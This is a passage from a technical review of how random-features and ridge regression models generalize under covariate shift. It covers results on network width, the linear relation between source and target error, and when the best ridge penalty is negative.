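Many pairs of shifts cannot be ordered, because the ratio of their target variances rises in some places and falls in others. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with four equally common source variances and two targets that arrange the same four values differently.

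| Source variance | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Target B | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

From the direction of smallest source variance to the largest, the ratio of A's variance to B's is 0.4, 5, 3 and 1/6. With least squares, B raises the error to 4.1 times its unshifted value, while A raises it to 2.9 times. B is worse because most of its variance is in the weakest source direction, where the coefficients are noisiest. A is worse for a model with a very strong penalty, which learns a little along the strongest source direction and almost nothing elsewhere, because A hardly varies along that direction.

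In the paper's calculations for random features, the error curves for targets A and B cross as either the width or the shape of the activation function σ changes, so ranking the two targets by error requires knowing the model.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also bound the effect of a shift that has no order relative to the source. If the scales are equal, the bias on the target is at most the unshifted bias times

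avg[λU]/avg[λ],

where U for a given direction is the largest ratio τ/λ among all directions with the same or smaller source variance. Using the smallest such ratio instead gives a lower bound, and both bounds hold for the total error too if v² ≤ ω. They are useful when the ratios are nearly in order. For target B, they say only that the bias is between 0.86 and 15 times its unshifted value.

### Kernel regression with a fixed signal

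An infinitely wide random-features model is a form of kernel regression, in which a similarity function between inputs, the kernel, specifies the features. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the average error under a shift for any kernel and any fixed true function. They write the true function as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions f_i, which are uncorrelated on the source and have a mean square of 1 there, with coefficients a_i. An overlap matrix O describes the shift. Its entry O_ij is the average of f_i f_j over the target, so without a shift O is the identity. After rearrangement, their formula is

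error on the target = B_T + (v² + B_S) · Σ_i O_ii(1 − m_i)² / (n − Σ_i(1 − m_i)²).

As before, m_i is the missed fraction and comes from one self-consistent equation. The source bias B_S is the sum of a_i²m_i², and the target bias B_T is the sum of a_i a_j m_i m_j O_ij over all pairs. For linear regression, O is the matrix T from the bounds of Tang and colleagues, extended from the head to all directions.

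With a linear kernel, a random isotropic signal and penalty γ_eff, the formula gives the same error as the infinite-width limit of Tripuraneni and colleagues. They wrote that they knew of no earlier result even for linear ridge regression under a shift. Canatar and colleagues derived their formula in the same year with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and the agreement between the two results supports both derivations.

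Because the signal is fixed, correlations between directions under the target distribution affect the bias, as they did for the interpolator. In the two-level example with θ = 0, suppose directions with equal source variance come in pairs with a target correlation of 0.5. The wide ReLU network's bias then rises from 0.092 to 0.139 if all true coefficients are 1, and falls to 0.046 if the two coefficients in each pair are 1 and −1. The formula for a random signal gives 0.092 in both cases.

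Canatar and colleagues tested their formula on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines from the MNIST collection. They kept the training distribution uniform and adjusted the probability of each test image, first to minimise the predicted error and then to maximise it, which produced a beneficial and a harmful shift for the same trained model. Images that were common in the first test distribution tended to be rare in the second. A network with three layers of 2,000 units and the corresponding kernel regression both had errors close to the predictions.

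They also kept the test distribution uniform and optimised the training distribution for a sample of 30 images. The optimised distribution put more weight on images near the centre of their class and gave a lower error than uniform sampling. With larger samples, however, a distribution optimised for 30 images could do worse than uniform sampling.

A linear example with 120 input dimensions shows why. The true function depends on 60 of them, but mostly on the first 40. With fewer than 60 examples, the model does better when the training inputs vary only along those 40 directions than when they vary along all 60, because it has fewer coefficients to learn. But it can't learn the other 20 coefficients, so the error from them remains however many examples it sees.

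The formula requires the exact target distribution and an eigendecomposition of the kernel, which takes a lot of computation for large data sets. It applies to neural networks only while they behave like kernel methods. It does not require normally distributed inputs, although the derivation treats the features as if they were normal. It also covers samples large enough for the model to learn nonlinear functions.

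### Structured signals and trained features

*Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a study of random features in financial forecasting, identifies only two earlier articles on the error of random-features ridge regression outside the training distribution, one by Tripuraneni and colleagues and one, for infinite width, by Canatar and colleagues. The formulas above do not cover changes in the relation between inputs and labels, which the paper calls posterior drift. It argues that these changes deserve at least as much study as covariate shift, and cites evidence that they can be more common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders.

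Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, combine finite width with a fixed signal of any structure. Their features are random but linear, so there is no remainder and ω is zero. They follow the error throughout training by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients using a small random batch of examples at each step. The error on the target has two parts, both weighted by the target covariance. One comes from the average path of the coefficients and the other from the randomness of the batches. They start from a simplified model of the training dynamics and cite earlier proofs and evidence for it instead of proving it completely.

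In all these models the first layer is fixed at initialization, whereas ordinary training changes it. Tripuraneni and colleagues named trained features as a direction for future work. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) analyses a network whose first layer has been updated once, on data with cluster structure. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that one step of feature learning counteracts the shrinkage from the ridge penalty, which lowers the bias and raises the variance. If the same trade-off holds under covariate shift, whether it helps will depend on the target distribution, because the bias and the variance weight the target variances differently.

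*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) shows that updating the first layer of a two-layer network can affect the kernel in the same way as keeping the original weights and changing the distribution. The paper suggests that a suitable distribution shift might therefore replace the early phase of training.

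## Model width, robustness, and predicting shifted error from unshifted error

The error of random-features regression depends on the network's width as well as the shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that once a network is wide enough to fit every training label, adding features lowers its error on both the source and target distributions and narrows the gap between them. As the width changes, the target error is also a linear function of the source error, so measuring source error can help predict performance on the target.

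Both results concern networks wider than the interpolation threshold, N = n, where the network has one random feature per training example. Only networks at least this wide can reproduce n arbitrary labels. Unless stated otherwise, the source and target inputs have the same overall scale and the penalty is zero, which makes these networks minimum-norm interpolators.

### What a finite width adds to the error

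Tripuraneni and colleagues derive the effect of width using random matrix theory. A shorter argument gives the same term by treating the features as normally distributed, which is accurate in the proportional limit.

Let f_j be the value of feature j on a test input, and F_ij its value on training example i. The best linear prediction of f_j from the feature's n training values leaves a remainder r_j:

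f_j = a_1F_1j + … + a_nF_nj + r_j.

The numbers a_i are the same for every feature, because all the first-layer weights come from one distribution. If c_1, …, c_N are the fitted second-layer coefficients, the network's prediction is c_1f_1 + … + c_Nf_N. The network fits the labels exactly, so c_1F_i1 + … + c_NF_iN = y_i for each training example, and the prediction becomes

(a_1y_1 + … + a_ny_n) + (c_1r_1 + … + c_Nr_N).

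The first bracket is the prediction of an infinitely wide network. The second is a random error with mean zero, which comes from the particular draw of first-layer weights. Its variance is the variance of r_j times the sum of the squared coefficients, and that sum falls like 1/(N − n). Averaged over the target inputs, the added error is

width term = n/(N − n) · (v² + avg[λm])/(ω + avg[λm]) · (ω + avg[τm]).

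The symbols are the same as in the previous section, where m is the missed fraction of each coefficient and ω is the features' built-in penalty. Only the last factor depends on the target, and it is proportional to the variance of r_j, the part of a target input's features that the training examples cannot account for.

### How width affects bias, variance and the gap

Proposition 5.3 of Tripuraneni and colleagues shows that the bias never rises as the network gets wider, with or without a ridge penalty. In their two-level example with α = 2 and φ = 0.5, the source bias of a ReLU network falls from 0.37, when there is one feature for every four examples, to 0.054 at the threshold. Without a penalty, it stays at 0.054 as the network gets wider still, because the random error in the prediction averages to zero over the first-layer weights.

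Proposition 5.4 states that the variance never increases with width above the threshold. The width term is the only part of the variance that changes in this range. The proof requires a zero penalty, but the paper's numerical results suggest that the conclusion also holds with a positive penalty.

By Proposition 5.5, once width is above the threshold, the error on a harder target minus the error on an easier one never increases as the model gets wider. The harder target has more of its variance in directions the model has learnt poorly, so the width-dependent term in its error is larger and shrinks more as width grows. The proposition also assumes a zero penalty.

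The table gives the formula's values for the α = 2 example with a noise variance of 0.1.

| Features per example | Source error | Harder target (θ = 0) | Easier target (θ = 2) | Harder target minus source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.508 | 0.348 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.249 | 0.142 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| Infinitely many | 0.109 | 0.162 | 0.073 | 0.053 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues plot the error for the same problem with a small penalty of 0.001, varying the width from 0.01 to 100 features per example and the shift power θ from −3 to 3. For every shift, the error peaks near the threshold and falls again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. The simulations mentioned earlier were of this problem, with 512 input dimensions and therefore 1,024 training examples.

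Robustness here means a smaller difference between the source and target errors. Their ratio can still increase, and in the table the harder target's error rises from 1.23 to 1.49 times the source error as the network widens. Width removes error that is large on both distributions, and the remaining error depends more on the shift. The extra features help keep the target error below a fixed limit, but assuming that the percentage increase over the source error stays fixed as the network widens would underestimate the wide network's target error.

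A fall in the difference between the two errors is also not an improvement once the difference is negative. In the earlier example with α = 4 and a noise variance of 4, the nominally harder target had the lower error, 1.65 compared with 2.00. At infinite width the errors are 1.23 and 1.73, so widening the network lowers both but increases the gap between them from 0.35 to 0.50.

If source and target differ in scale, the bias and gap results need further conditions. The bias result requires ξ, the ratio of the features' target slope to their source slope, to be at most 1. The gap result requires the same two conditions on the features as the ordering of total errors, but requires no limit on the label noise. The variance result needs no condition on scale.

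Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example in which extra features eventually raise both the bias and the total error. It uses the activation function x·exp(−x²), a source variance of 1, a target variance of 1/4 and a fixed penalty of 0.1. Here ξ is about 2.8, so a network that had learnt about a third of a coefficient would be nearly right on the target, and one that had learnt more would overestimate it.

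### Why a wide network's overfitting is still not benign

Overfitting in the proportional limit is tempered, and extra width does not make it benign. The source error in the table never falls below 0.109, however many features the model has, and bias accounts for 0.054 of that. Without label noise, the error would still be 0.073.

The error vanishes if the number of examples per input dimension grows without limit. As φ falls toward zero, the infinite-width formula approaches v²φ on the source and v²φ · avg[τ/λ] on the target, the same values as for ordinary least squares. This would be benign overfitting on both distributions, but the theorem assumes that φ stays fixed. With enough examples per dimension, the network would also start to learn nonlinear functions, which the formula leaves out.

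### More features are not more input dimensions

In the linear models of the earlier sections, each coefficient belongs to an input direction, so enlarging the model also changes the data. Adding tail directions while keeping the tail sum fixed helped by spreading label noise more thinly. A random-features network can grow while its inputs and training examples stay the same, and widening it helps by making its set of features less variable.

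Adding input dimensions can even have the opposite effect. Suppose we double the input dimension in the α = 2 example while keeping the number of training examples, the two variance levels and the total signal the same. The aspect ratio φ rises from 0.5 to 1. Even at infinite width, the error rises from 0.109 to 0.275 on the source and from 0.162 to 0.377 on the harder target, because the same number of examples has to determine twice as many coefficients. The claim that overparameterization improves robustness therefore holds for width in this model, but it can't be assumed for models that gain parameters because their inputs have more dimensions.

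### Wider networks and ensembles on benign data

In *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024) study width on data whose source covariance satisfies Bartlett and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting. They fit a ReLU random-features network with far more features than examples and no ridge penalty. The true function may be nonlinear.

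Their target distribution adds a random shift δ to each input x, and the label follows the same function as before, evaluated at x + δ. In their example, a model predicts men's weight from their height, and men in the target country are generally taller. The shift must be independent of x and of the label noise, but it may be comparable in size to the input itself. The target error is the worst error over a set of allowed shift distributions.

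Under these assumptions, the source excess risk goes to zero as the sample grows, while the target excess risk stays at a constant level. More features reduce that constant. As in the linear model, label noise stored in the nearly orthogonal tails of the training examples adds little error on the source, but the shift increases that error. Since δ does not depend on any particular training example, it preserves the near-orthogonality, which extra features strengthen.

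The result depends on the shift δ being independent of the input, unlike in an adversarial attack, where an opponent chooses a small change to each input to do the most damage. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work by Hao and Zhang showing that, under such attacks, the error of a benign interpolator grows without limit as the sample grows, and more overparameterization makes it more vulnerable. Independence also makes Σ_T equal to Σ_S plus the second-moment matrix of δ, so the target varies at least as much as the source in every direction. The result therefore doesn't cover the equal-scale shifts of Tripuraneni and colleagues, in which some variances rise and others fall.

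The two papers also differ on where extra width helps. In the table's example, the width term on the harder target is 0.346 at two features per example and only 0.0035 at a hundred, so a network with far more features than examples gains almost nothing from more width. Hao and colleagues find a substantial gain in that range for inputs with a benign covariance. Neither result establishes how wide a trained network should be in practice.

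Hao and colleagues also prove that averaging several independently initialized networks lowers the target error in much the same way as widening one network. The short argument above gives the size of this effect in the proportional limit. If M networks share their training data but have independent first layers, averaging their predictions divides the width term by M. The average then has the same error as one network of width

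n + M(N − n).

The average of five networks with two features per example matches a single network with six, although the five have ten features in total. In the table's example, the average has an error of 0.23 on the harder target, compared with 0.51 for each network alone and 0.20 for one network with all ten features. Averaging more networks moves the error toward the infinite-width value but never below it.

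Hao and colleagues contrast their result with theories that suggest the opposite. One classical bound on the target error grows with the complexity of the model class, but the error itself need not grow with the bound. Several later analyses find that larger models rely more easily on features whose connection to the label is unstable. These analyses are harder to dismiss, because the independent shifts that Hao and colleagues study do not create or break such connections.

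### The straight line between source and target error

Above the threshold, the source and target errors both equal an infinite-width value plus n/(N − n) times a constant. Eliminating n/(N − n) between the two expressions gives Proposition 5.6 of Tripuraneni and colleagues:

target error = E₀ + slope · source error, with slope = (ω + avg[τm])/(ω + avg[λm]).

Neither E₀ nor the slope depends on the width. In the table, whenever the source error falls by 0.1, the error falls by 0.114 on the harder target and by 0.091 on the easier one.

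The slope measures how much of the features the training examples leave unexplained on target inputs, relative to source inputs. It is above 1 for a hard shift, which puts more variance in directions with a large missed fraction m, and below 1 for an easy shift. The relation also holds for shifts that are neither hard nor easy in this sense, but the slope could then be above or below 1.

A larger ω moves the slope closer to 1, because the nonlinear remainders are equally large on two distributions of equal scale. In the α = 2 example, m is at most 0.36 in any direction, so no equal-scale target can have a slope above 1.28. The slope also approaches 1 when there are very few examples per dimension, because the model then learns almost nothing in any direction.

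Label noise raises both errors but does not change the slope. One can therefore calculate the slope from the activation function, the sample size and the two input covariances, without target labels. The constant E₀, however, depends on the noise variance and on the assumption that the signal is random with no preferred direction. Measuring the target error once on labelled data, together with the corresponding source error, would also determine the line.

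### Where the line fails

Below the threshold, the missed fractions change with the width, and so do the bias and the remaining variance. The relation is then a curve. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with α = 3, θ = −1/2, φ = 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.01. The target variances are 0.4 where the source has 3, and 1.2 where the source has 1/3. For this problem the line has a slope of 1.44, and the formula gives these values without a penalty:

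| Features per example | Source error | Target error | Target error predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Infinitely many | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A network with almost no features predicts roughly zero for every input, which gives an error of 1 on both distributions. Adding the first few features lowers the source error to 0.80 but raises the target error to 1.18. Each random feature mixes all the input directions, so when the network uses a feature to fit signal in the high-variance directions, its predictions also respond to the low-variance directions, where the target inputs vary much more than the source inputs.

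A positive ridge penalty also bends the line above the threshold. For several small penalties, Tripuraneni and colleagues drew a straight line between the errors of a network barely above the threshold and those of an extremely wide one, then measured how far the errors at intermediate widths departed from it. The departures were so small that they were hard to see without a separate plot.

The line also holds only when width alone changes. Changing the number of training examples changes φ and the missed fractions, so the errors no longer fall on the line. In the α = 2 example, a network with about 2.8 features per training example has a source error of 0.275 and an error of 0.35 on the harder target. An infinitely wide network trained on half as many examples has the same source error, but its error on the harder target is 0.38.

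### Straight lines in image classification

Tripuraneni and colleagues set out to explain a pattern that others had found in trained image classifiers. Recht and colleagues (2019) compared classifiers on the original test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with a natural shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues report that each additional percentage point of accuracy on the original set tended to bring 1.7 points on the new one. Miller and colleagues (2021), among others, later observed linear trends in other settings.

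The paper also replots accuracies from earlier studies on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Across various models, the slope is 1.37 on a version of the images with greyscale corruptions and 0.95 on images whose labels human annotators agreed on most. In the α = 3 example, the formula gives 1.44 for the hard shift and 0.90 for an easy one with θ = 1.5. Both the measured and predicted slopes are above 1 for the hard shift and below 1 for the easy one, but how closely their values agree means little, because the paper chose the theoretical shifts for illustration and did not estimate them from the images.

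The evidence is weaker than the resemblance between the plots suggests. The theory concerns squared error in networks that differ only in width, whereas the data are accuracies of trained classifiers that differ in many ways. The paper also classifies the image sets as hard or easy from their descriptions, without measuring their covariances. A slope above 1 on a harder test set needs no special mechanism, because any straight line that lies below the line of equal accuracy and meets it at 100 percent has a slope above 1.

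Recht and colleagues' data also show a rough counterpart to the bend below the threshold. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that the data depart from a straight line at low accuracy, as one would expect if very poor models are close to guessing on both test sets.

### When source error stops being a guide

A lower source error only has to imply a lower target error for source error to be useful in choosing between models; the relation need not be linear. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, prove such a relation for a family of regularized linear models under their own model of the shift. The relation holds across training-set sizes, penalties, loss functions and levels of label noise, so two models in the family with equal source error have equal target error even if they differ in these respects.

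The relation is this general because the theorem restricts the shift. For regression with squared error, the shift must be task-independent, meaning that its effect on the inputs does not depend on what the model has to predict. The theorem also applies to very large problems, and in finite dimensions individual models can depart from the relation locally. The theorem does not cover the shift in the α = 2 example, because two models there had the same source error of 0.275 but different target errors.

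In other settings the trend can break down altogether. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) identifies one cause as the combination of label noise and nuisance features, which are inputs that carry no information about the label.

This combination can reverse the relation between source and target error in the linear interpolator, which stores label noise in tail directions. Those directions are nuisance features when they carry no signal. In the benign version of the running example, more training data cut the noise error on the source a hundredfold but raised it tenfold on a target that varies equally in every direction. Selecting among these models by source error alone would favor the one with the most training data, which has by far the largest noise error on the target.

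## Choosing the ridge penalty for a shifted test distribution

The usual way to choose a ridge penalty is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out source data. Under covariate shift, this can select a penalty that performs badly on the target. In the running example, with a noise variance of 0.1 and a squared signal size of 1, the penalty with the lowest source error is about −4. Compared with the interpolator, it lowers the excess risk on the source from 0.020 to 0.017. On a target that varies equally in every direction, however, it raises the excess risk from 1.02 to 2.7. The best penalty for that target is about 33, which gives an excess risk of 0.21.

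In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) study when the best ridge penalty for a target distribution is positive or negative, and when it is the same as the best penalty for the source distribution.

### What a negative penalty does

With a negative γ, the ridge criterion ‖y − Xb‖² + γ‖b‖² has no minimum in an overparameterized model, because coefficients can grow without limit in directions orthogonal to the training inputs, lowering the criterion without changing the fit. But if every eigenvalue of XXᵀ + γI is positive, the formula β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + γI)⁻¹y still minimizes the criterion among coefficient vectors in the span of the training inputs.

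In the running example, the tail already acts on the head as a penalty of S = 10. Setting γ = −4 reduces the total penalty to 6, so the fit shrinks each head coefficient by about 6 percent instead of 9, but it also makes the tail coefficients that store label noise larger.

A ridge model with a nonzero penalty γ doesn't interpolate its training data. Along an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue s, the fitted values are s/(s + γ) times the labels. This fraction is less than 1 when the penalty is positive and more than 1 when it is negative, so a negative penalty makes the model overshoot the training labels, including their noise.

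The penalty has to stay above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which is about −8.2 in the running example. Close to that limit, the noise in the coefficients grows without bound. Patil and colleagues write the penalty per training example, a = γ/n, and give its lower limit for large problems in two steps. They find the κ_min at which the sum of λ_i²/(λ_i + κ_min)² over all directions equals n, and then compute

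a_min = κ_min · [1 − (1/n) · Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ_min)].

The paper's main text omits the factor κ_min on the second term, but its appendix includes it. If all source variances are 1, the limit is −(√φ − 1)², where φ is the aspect ratio d/n. Earlier papers multiplied this expression by the smallest source variance, which can rule out usable penalties when the variances differ. In one example with φ = 10, the best penalty lies beyond that cruder limit.

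### The target error at any penalty

Proposition 1 of Patil and colleagues gives the error in the proportional limit for every allowed penalty. It depends on a total penalty κ, which combines the explicit penalty with the one that the data supply:

κ = a + (κ/n) · Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

At a = 0 this is the κ from the near-exact formula for the interpolator. As before, the average fit misses a fraction m_i = κ/(λ_i + κ) of the coefficient in direction i. Let e be the list of missed coefficients m_iβ_i. Then

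excess risk on the target = eᵀΣ_T e + G · (v² + eᵀΣ_S e),

G = Σ_i λ_iτ_i/(λ_i + κ)² / (n − Σ_i λ_i²/(λ_i + κ)²).

The kernel formula of Canatar and colleagues has the same two parts, missed signal and noise, but Proposition 1 also covers negative penalties and labels that don't follow a linear model. For such labels, β is the best linear approximation on the source, and the rest of the label counts as noise. The proposition requires the input coordinates to be independent after a linear transformation and the source variances to be bounded away from zero and infinity.

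### When source data are enough to choose the penalty

Suppose the true coefficients are random draws with mean zero and the same variance c, independent of each other. Proposition 3 states that the best penalty is then

γ = v²/c,

or φ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio ‖β‖²/v² in the paper's per-example units. It depends on neither covariance matrix.

To see why, take a direction in which the training inputs have sample variance s. The expected squared error of the ridge coefficient in that direction is

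(a²c + v²s/n)/(s + a)².

A larger penalty loses more signal but reduces the noise, and the two effects balance at a = v²/(nc) for every s. Since the same penalty is best in every direction, it doesn't depend on how much weight the target gives to each. Correlations between directions don't matter either, because with independent coefficients and noise, the errors in different sample directions are uncorrelated. The argument holds for any set of training inputs, not only in the limit.

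Under this assumption, a practitioner can tune the penalty without seeing any target data. For example, generalized cross-validation estimates the error on new source data from the training set alone. Patil, Wei and colleagues proved in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (2021) that for linear models this estimate converges to the true source error uniformly over a range of penalties that includes zero and some negative values.

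*Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran, 2026) considers training data that fall into clusters with different input distributions. When the coefficients are random, a well-tuned ridge regression on the pooled data always predicts better than an ensemble of ridge regressions tuned separately on each cluster.

But equal-variance random coefficients are a strong assumption, which Patil and colleagues call generally unrealistic. In the running example, all the signal lies in ten of 10,010 directions, which is why the best penalty could be −4 on the source and 33 on the target. Tuning the penalty on source data also works if source and target error rise and fall together, as they do under the shifts studied in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*.

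### The best penalty for a fixed signal

Theorem 4 of Patil and colleagues covers a fixed signal in three cases.

If there are more training examples than dimensions (φ below 1), the best penalty is never negative, whatever the target covariance. Least squares has no bias in this case, so a negative penalty could only add bias and increase variance.

If φ is above 1 and the target inputs vary equally in every direction, the best penalty is again not negative. The error is then the squared length of the coefficient error. Without noise, the interpolator exactly recovers the part of β in the span of the training inputs, and no penalty can recover the rest. A penalty of zero therefore minimizes the bias, and with label noise the best penalty is positive.

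The last case reverses the roles: the source varies equally in every direction, and the target doesn't. With all source variances equal to 1 and φ above 1, the best penalty is negative if

βᵀΣ_Tβ > avg[τ] · (‖β‖² + (φ/(φ − 1))³ · v²),

where avg[τ] is the average target variance. The left side is the label variance that the signal produces on the target. The first term on the right is what a signal of the same size would produce if it were spread evenly over all directions. A negative optimum therefore requires the target inputs to vary most along the directions that carry the signal, by a margin that depends on the noise.

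For φ = 1.5, the equation for κ becomes κ = a + 1.5κ/(1 + κ), which gives κ = φ − 1 = 0.5 at zero penalty. The interpolator then shrinks each coefficient by a third on average, and the condition multiplies the noise variance by (1.5/0.5)³ = 27. This factor is about 1.4 at φ = 10 and 8 at φ = 2, but it reaches 1,331 at φ = 1.1. Near the interpolation threshold, therefore, even slight noise rules out a negative optimal penalty.

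The condition above differs from the printed one, which divides both signal terms by the dimension d but not the noise term. Differentiating the formula in Proposition 1 at zero penalty shows that only the trace of Σ_T should be divided by d, and that the best penalty for this kind of source is negative only if the condition holds. The paper's illustration confirms the correction. It has φ = 1.5, a noise variance of 0.01 and a squared signal size of 0.5, and the signal produces a label variance of about 0.83 on the target. This exceeds 0.5 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.77, consistent with the negative optimum the paper plots. With 500 dimensions, the printed condition would require a label variance above 135.

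A stronger shift makes the effect easier to see. In this example, φ is still 1.5 and the source variances are still equal. The signal has size 1 and lies along a single direction. The target variance is 10 in that direction and averages 1 over all directions. With a noise variance of 0.1, the condition holds because 10 exceeds 1 + 2.7.

| Choice of penalty | a = γ/n | Signal missed on average | Source excess risk | Target excess risk |
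|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the source | 0.15 | 45% | 0.45 | 2.31 |
| Zero (interpolator) | 0 | 33% | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| Best on the target | −0.03 | 28% | 0.69 | 1.41 |

Validation on source data would choose a penalty of 0.15, which makes the target error 50% larger than the interpolator's. If the direction with high target variance carried no signal, 0.15 would also be the best penalty for the target. We can't distinguish these cases from covariances alone, so choosing the penalty requires knowing where the signal lies as well as having unlabelled target inputs.

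### What a negative optimum means for the interpolator

When the condition holds, the error rises steadily as the penalty increases from zero, so the interpolator has lower error than ridge regression with any positive penalty. Patil and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why interpolating models do well in practice.

The interpolator can have a large error even when the optimal penalty is negative, and that error need not go to zero with more data. In the table, its excess risk on the target is 15 times the noise variance. The optimal penalty is negative because the built-in penalty removes too much signal, and a model that overshoots its labels recovers some of it. Fitting the noise still adds error. Moving from zero to the optimal penalty reduces the missed-signal error from 1.33 to 1.07 but increases the noise error from 0.20 to 0.34.

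The sign of the best penalty also doesn't show how much the penalty helps. In the paper's illustration with the threshold of 0.77, the formula gives a best a of about −0.004, which lowers the excess risk by less than 0.1% compared with the interpolator. But in the running example, a penalty of −4 reduces the source error by nearly a fifth.

### When the coefficients change as well

With more examples than dimensions, covariate shift can't make the best penalty negative, but a change in the relation between inputs and labels can. Patil and colleagues call this change regression shift and cover it in Theorem 5. The inputs have the same covariance in the training and test distributions, but the best coefficients change from β to β_T.

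If all variances are 1 and there is very little noise, a negative penalty is best whenever βᵀβ_T exceeds ‖β‖², which means that the component of the target coefficients β_T along the training coefficients β is longer than β itself. The fitted coefficients are then too small for the target, and a negative penalty enlarges them.

Suppose β_T = 2β, with φ = 0.5, a squared signal size of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. Ordinary least squares has an excess risk of 1.01 on the target. The penalty can't go below −0.086, and the best value, a ≈ −0.065, lowers the excess risk to 0.77. Doubling the least-squares coefficients would lower it to 0.04. The negative penalty only partly compensates for the wrong coefficients, and it would make the model worse on any target where β is still correct.

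Covariate shift and regression shift are harder to separate when the true relation is curved. Patil and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in Σ with the best linear coefficients held fixed. In the earlier example, where the label depends on the cube of a reading, doubling the reading's variance doubled the best slope even though the relation stayed the same. For a linear model, that covariate shift is also a regression shift, and a negative penalty could be best even with plenty of data.

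### Why more data helps a well-tuned model

More training data can increase an interpolator's target error, as it did for some targets in the running example. A fixed penalty doesn't prevent this. When all source variances are 1 and the source and target distributions are the same, the proof of Theorem 8 shows that the noise error for a given a peaks at φ = 1 + a. A model with fewer examples than at this peak can therefore get worse as it receives more.

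Theorem 7 states that this can't happen if the penalty is optimal for the target at each sample size. In the proportional limit, the error with this penalty never increases as φ falls, under any combination of covariate and regression shift.

The paper's proof relates ridge regression to averages of models fitted to random subsamples of the data, but the error formula also gives a short argument that the error under the best penalty falls as the sample grows. When κ is fixed, the missed fractions are fixed too, and the sample size affects the error only through G. More examples increase the denominator of G and leave its numerator unchanged, so the error falls. We can always adjust the explicit penalty to keep κ fixed as we add data, and the best penalty does at least as well. The same argument works when the penalty must be nonnegative.

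The theorem assumes a choice that is optimal for the target, so it gives no such guarantee to someone who tunes on source data.

The subsampling argument also shows a limit of ensembles, because averaging interpolators fit to random subsets of the data acts like a positive ridge penalty. Such an average can match the best ridge regression when there are fewer dimensions than examples and no regression shift, but not in an overparameterized model where the best penalty is negative.

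### Handwritten digits with some classes removed

Patil and colleagues used MNIST images to test how a shift affects the best penalty. They turned each image into 1,000 random features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of its pixels. A ridge regression with an unpenalised intercept then predicted the digit as a number from 0 to 9. They averaged the results over 100 training sets of 64 images each.

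Removing all images of certain digits from a held-out set of 10,000 shifted the test distribution. The last column below is a simple calculation that assumes the remaining digits are equally common.

| Digits removed from the test set | Best penalty | Average squared distance of the labels from 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 9.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 | 10.0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 | 10.5 |
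| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 | 10.3 |

The paper's appendix states that the best penalty becomes positive again when the 1s are removed too, so the value of +1.44 printed in the last row of the table is right. The table's caption is wrong about that row, since it says that the best penalty becomes more negative as the shift grows, which would suggest −1.44. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing the 1s weakens the alignment between signal and target inputs.

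The labels may also play a part. A penalty pulls predictions toward the average training label, which is about 4.5. Removing 4, 3 and 2 increases the remaining labels' average distance from 4.5, so the pull does more harm and a smaller penalty is better. Removing 1, which is far from 4.5, slightly reduces that distance. These changes match the direction of every change in the table, but the last one is too small to explain a jump from −0.48 to 1.44 by itself.

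The experiment shows that a shift in real images can change the sign of the best penalty, but it doesn't isolate the mechanism of Theorem 4. Removing digits hardly changes which number a given image shows, so the shift is close to a pure covariate shift. But a linear model in random features is only an approximation, and its best coefficients can differ between the full and reduced test sets.

In the same setting, the error of the best ridge regression fell steadily on all five test sets as the training set grew from 25 to 200 images. This agrees with Theorem 7.

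### Tuning a random-features network

The choice of validation data also affects how the error changes with width. Tripuraneni and colleagues computed the error of random-features regression twice, once with the penalty tuned for the source and once with it tuned for the target. They used ReLU features, a two-level source with α = 4, two examples per input dimension and a noise variance of 1, and searched only nonnegative penalties.

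When the penalty was tuned on the target distribution, the peak near the interpolation threshold disappeared and target error never rose as the network got wider. When the penalty was tuned on the source distribution, target error still peaked under hard shifts, though no longer at the threshold. Widening a network can therefore increase its target error even when the penalty is carefully tuned on source data.

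For hard shifts, the best penalty for the target distribution is much larger than the best penalty for the training distribution below the interpolation threshold, but the two are similar above it. At about two features per training example, the best penalty for the target was the same for every shift strength, and Tripuraneni and colleagues could not explain why.

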